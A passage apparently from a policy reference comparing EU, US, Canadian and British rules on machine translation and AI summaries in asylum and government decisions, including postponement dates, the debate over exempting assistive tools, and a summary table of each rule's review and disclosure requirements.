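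The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI are not binding. They were originally due on 2 February 2026, before the high-risk rules were supposed to start, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

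### Postponement to 2027 and beyond

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them through an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that took effect on 27 July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including asylum tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

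Systems already in use in December 2027 will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An asylum office that introduced a high-risk tool today and left it unchanged could use it for more than three and a half years without meeting the oversight duties.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

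### Federal agencies in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the American federal rules. Its Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had the most specific provision on translation of any rule discussed here. It required agencies to presume that certain AI uses affected people's rights. These included live interpretation or translation "without a competent interpreter or translator present" when the conversation directly informed an agency's decision or action, and translation of official messages to people whose replies would be legally binding.

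The first presumption would have covered a border agent questioning someone through an app, but perhaps not a caseworker running a written statement through the same app, because there was no live conversation. Unless an agency rebutted the presumption, it had to test the tool in realistic conditions, train its users and tell people when the AI contributed to a decision against them. Agencies had to comply by December 2024, so these duties were in force for only about four months.

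The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025), but kept much of the old structure. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. M-25-21's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

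This test depends on how much the decision relies on the output, so it could cover a translated statement that causes someone to lose an asylum claim, as in the Pashto case. But an agency classifies a tool before using it, when nobody knows which sentences will affect a decision. If the agency considers the tool a communication aid, it can easily conclude that the officer's judgment, not the translation, is the principal basis for decisions.

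According to the National Law Review, agencies using high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a remedy or appeal. They must stop using tools that don't comply. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The National Law Review's list doesn't include a duty to tell affected people that AI was involved, and people who aren't told will find it harder to appeal. The memo binds only federal agencies, so it wouldn't cover the state troopers who asked drivers for consent through Google Translate.

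On 1 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making English the official language of the United States. It revoked an order from 2000 that had told agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their services, and let agencies decide whether to keep their existing translations and interpreters. In July, the Justice Department issued guidance that encouraged agencies to cut nonessential services in other languages and to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate. Software is now more likely to do work that interpreters once did, and the executive order has no rule about who should check the result.

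Immigration courts have no policy specifically on AI translation and still rely on the translator's certificate. In 2024, the US health department set a clearer rule for hospitals, insurers and other organizations receiving its funds. A qualified human translator had to review a machine translation if the text was critical to a patient's rights or benefits, if accuracy was essential, or if the original contained complex or technical language. An equivalent rule for asylum cases would have required someone who reads Persian to check the translation of Leila's summons.

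### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of a human decision-maker. A department must first fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which puts the system at one of four levels according to its possible effects. A person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, while the system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two. The directive doesn't require the person to be able to read the applicant's language, or to read the original document if the system has summarized it.

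Departments must announce before a decision that they will use such a system, and they must explain the decision afterwards. They must also publish the impact assessment and information about how well the system works, but they do not have to publish a rate of material errors.

This looks much stronger than the exemption in the EU, but a department can avoid it by deciding that a tool doesn't assist judgment. The immigration department takes this view of summaries and has made a similar argument about Chinook. Notice can also come too late for an applicant to correct errors before the decision. Kémy Adé first learned about the generative AI from her refusal letter.

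### British guidance and data protection law

The British government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025 as guidance for civil servants, has ten principles, one of which is that departments should have meaningful human control at the right stages. It also warns against leaving significant decisions to generative AI alone and encourages openness with the public. Claimants can't enforce it directly, and the barristers who advised Open Rights Group thought the Home Office was probably not following it.

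The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register in which central government departments describe their algorithmic tools. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. A tool that writes summaries for caseworkers deciding asylum claims seems to fit. The register can inform researchers and lawyers, but it doesn't require anyone to review an output or notify a particular claimant.

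The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is legally binding, but its safeguards apply more narrowly, to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The organization must tell the person about such a decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, organizations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

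Home Office caseworkers decide asylum claims themselves, so the department can argue that none of these safeguards apply to its summary tool. That argument is convincing if the caseworker has read the whole transcript. It is much weaker if the caseworker wrote the refusal from a faulty summary, but the claimant would have to know this had happened to challenge it. The Act doesn't specify whether a person who reads only a machine summary of the evidence is meaningfully involved in the decision.

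### The dispute over assistive tools

The most important gap in these rules is their treatment of tools that only assist a human decision-maker. In the EU, translation and neutral summaries can be exempt from the strictest duties as preparatory tasks. The US rules apply only if the output is a principal basis for a decision, and the safeguards in Britain's 2025 Act apply only if there is no meaningful human involvement. Canada's directive covers assistance, but the country's immigration department doesn't count summaries as assistance. Nearly every case in this reference involved a human decision-maker, so rules aimed at automated decisions would have prevented few of the errors.

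There are good reasons to treat assistive tools more lightly. If an agency receives 1,000 files with 10,000 foreign-language words each, translating them at 2,500 words a day would take 4,000 working days, or about a year's work for 18 professional translators. Software could finish in hours. Most of those pages will never affect a decision, and a caseworker may need only a rough translation to find the few that do. Delay also harms applicants, who may wait months while a translator works through papers that don't matter.

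For some languages, no qualified person may be available. A Dinka speaker's realistic alternative to software may be a poor interpreter on the telephone. Strict rules could also push officials toward unapproved tools. This can happen easily, as when the American manual told officers to paste refugees' posts into Google Translate. An official translation tool with light requirements may be safer than a free app with none.

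The weakness of this case is its assumption that preparing evidence has little effect on the assessment. An officer can check software's guess about an applicant's region of origin against her documents and answers, but an officer who can't read Persian has nothing to check a translation against, because the translation is the evidence. Yet the EU's draft puts the guess under its strictest duties and exempts the translation. It even classifies as high-risk any software that helps an authority examine complaints about faulty interpretation, if the complaint could affect the applicant's eligibility.

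The case for exempting a tool depends on its errors being rare or harmless, but the exemption removes the duties that would produce evidence of this. A developer could classify even a tool with the Home Office's failure rate as preparatory, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose.

EU asylum law lets applicants correct the transcript of a recorded interview, regardless of what the AI Act requires. This right makes the exemption much less dangerous for interview transcripts, but it doesn't help with a document or social media post that an official translates alone.

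The cost argument also justifies only part of the exemption. It is a good reason not to check all 10 million words, but the hypothetical agency could still check the words its decisions rely on. If each decision relies on about 500 translated words, a bilingual reader who checks 5,000 words a day could compare all the relied-on words with the originals in 100 working days, a fortieth of the time a full translation would take. This check would have caught the wrong pronoun in the Pashto case, but it would miss a favorable sentence that the software had garbled or left out, because no decision would rely on it. A rule could cover that gap by requiring the agency to give the applicant the output before the decision.

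The table gives each rule's answers to the five questions, counting only what the rule itself requires.

| Rule | Trigger | Required reviewer | Must read the source language? | Affected person told? | Error rates published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools (from December 2027) | AI that helps examine asylum, visa or residence applications | Trained staff chosen by the authority | No | Yes | No |
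| EU AI Act, exempt tools | Preparatory tasks, including translation and neutral summaries | None | No | No | No |
| US memo of 2024 (replaced) | Principal basis for a decision; presumed for live translation without an interpreter | Trained staff | No, but a competent interpreter's presence avoided the presumption | Yes, after an adverse decision | No |
| US memo M-25-21 | Principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Trained staff | No | No | No |
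| Canadian directive | Technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment | A person decides at the two higher impact levels | No | Yes | No, only general information on performance |
| UK AI Playbook | Government use of AI | Staff with meaningful control (guidance only) | No | Encouraged | No |
| UK algorithm register | Tools with significant influence on public decisions | None | No | Only through the register | No |
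| UK data law of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | A person, on request | No | Yes | No |
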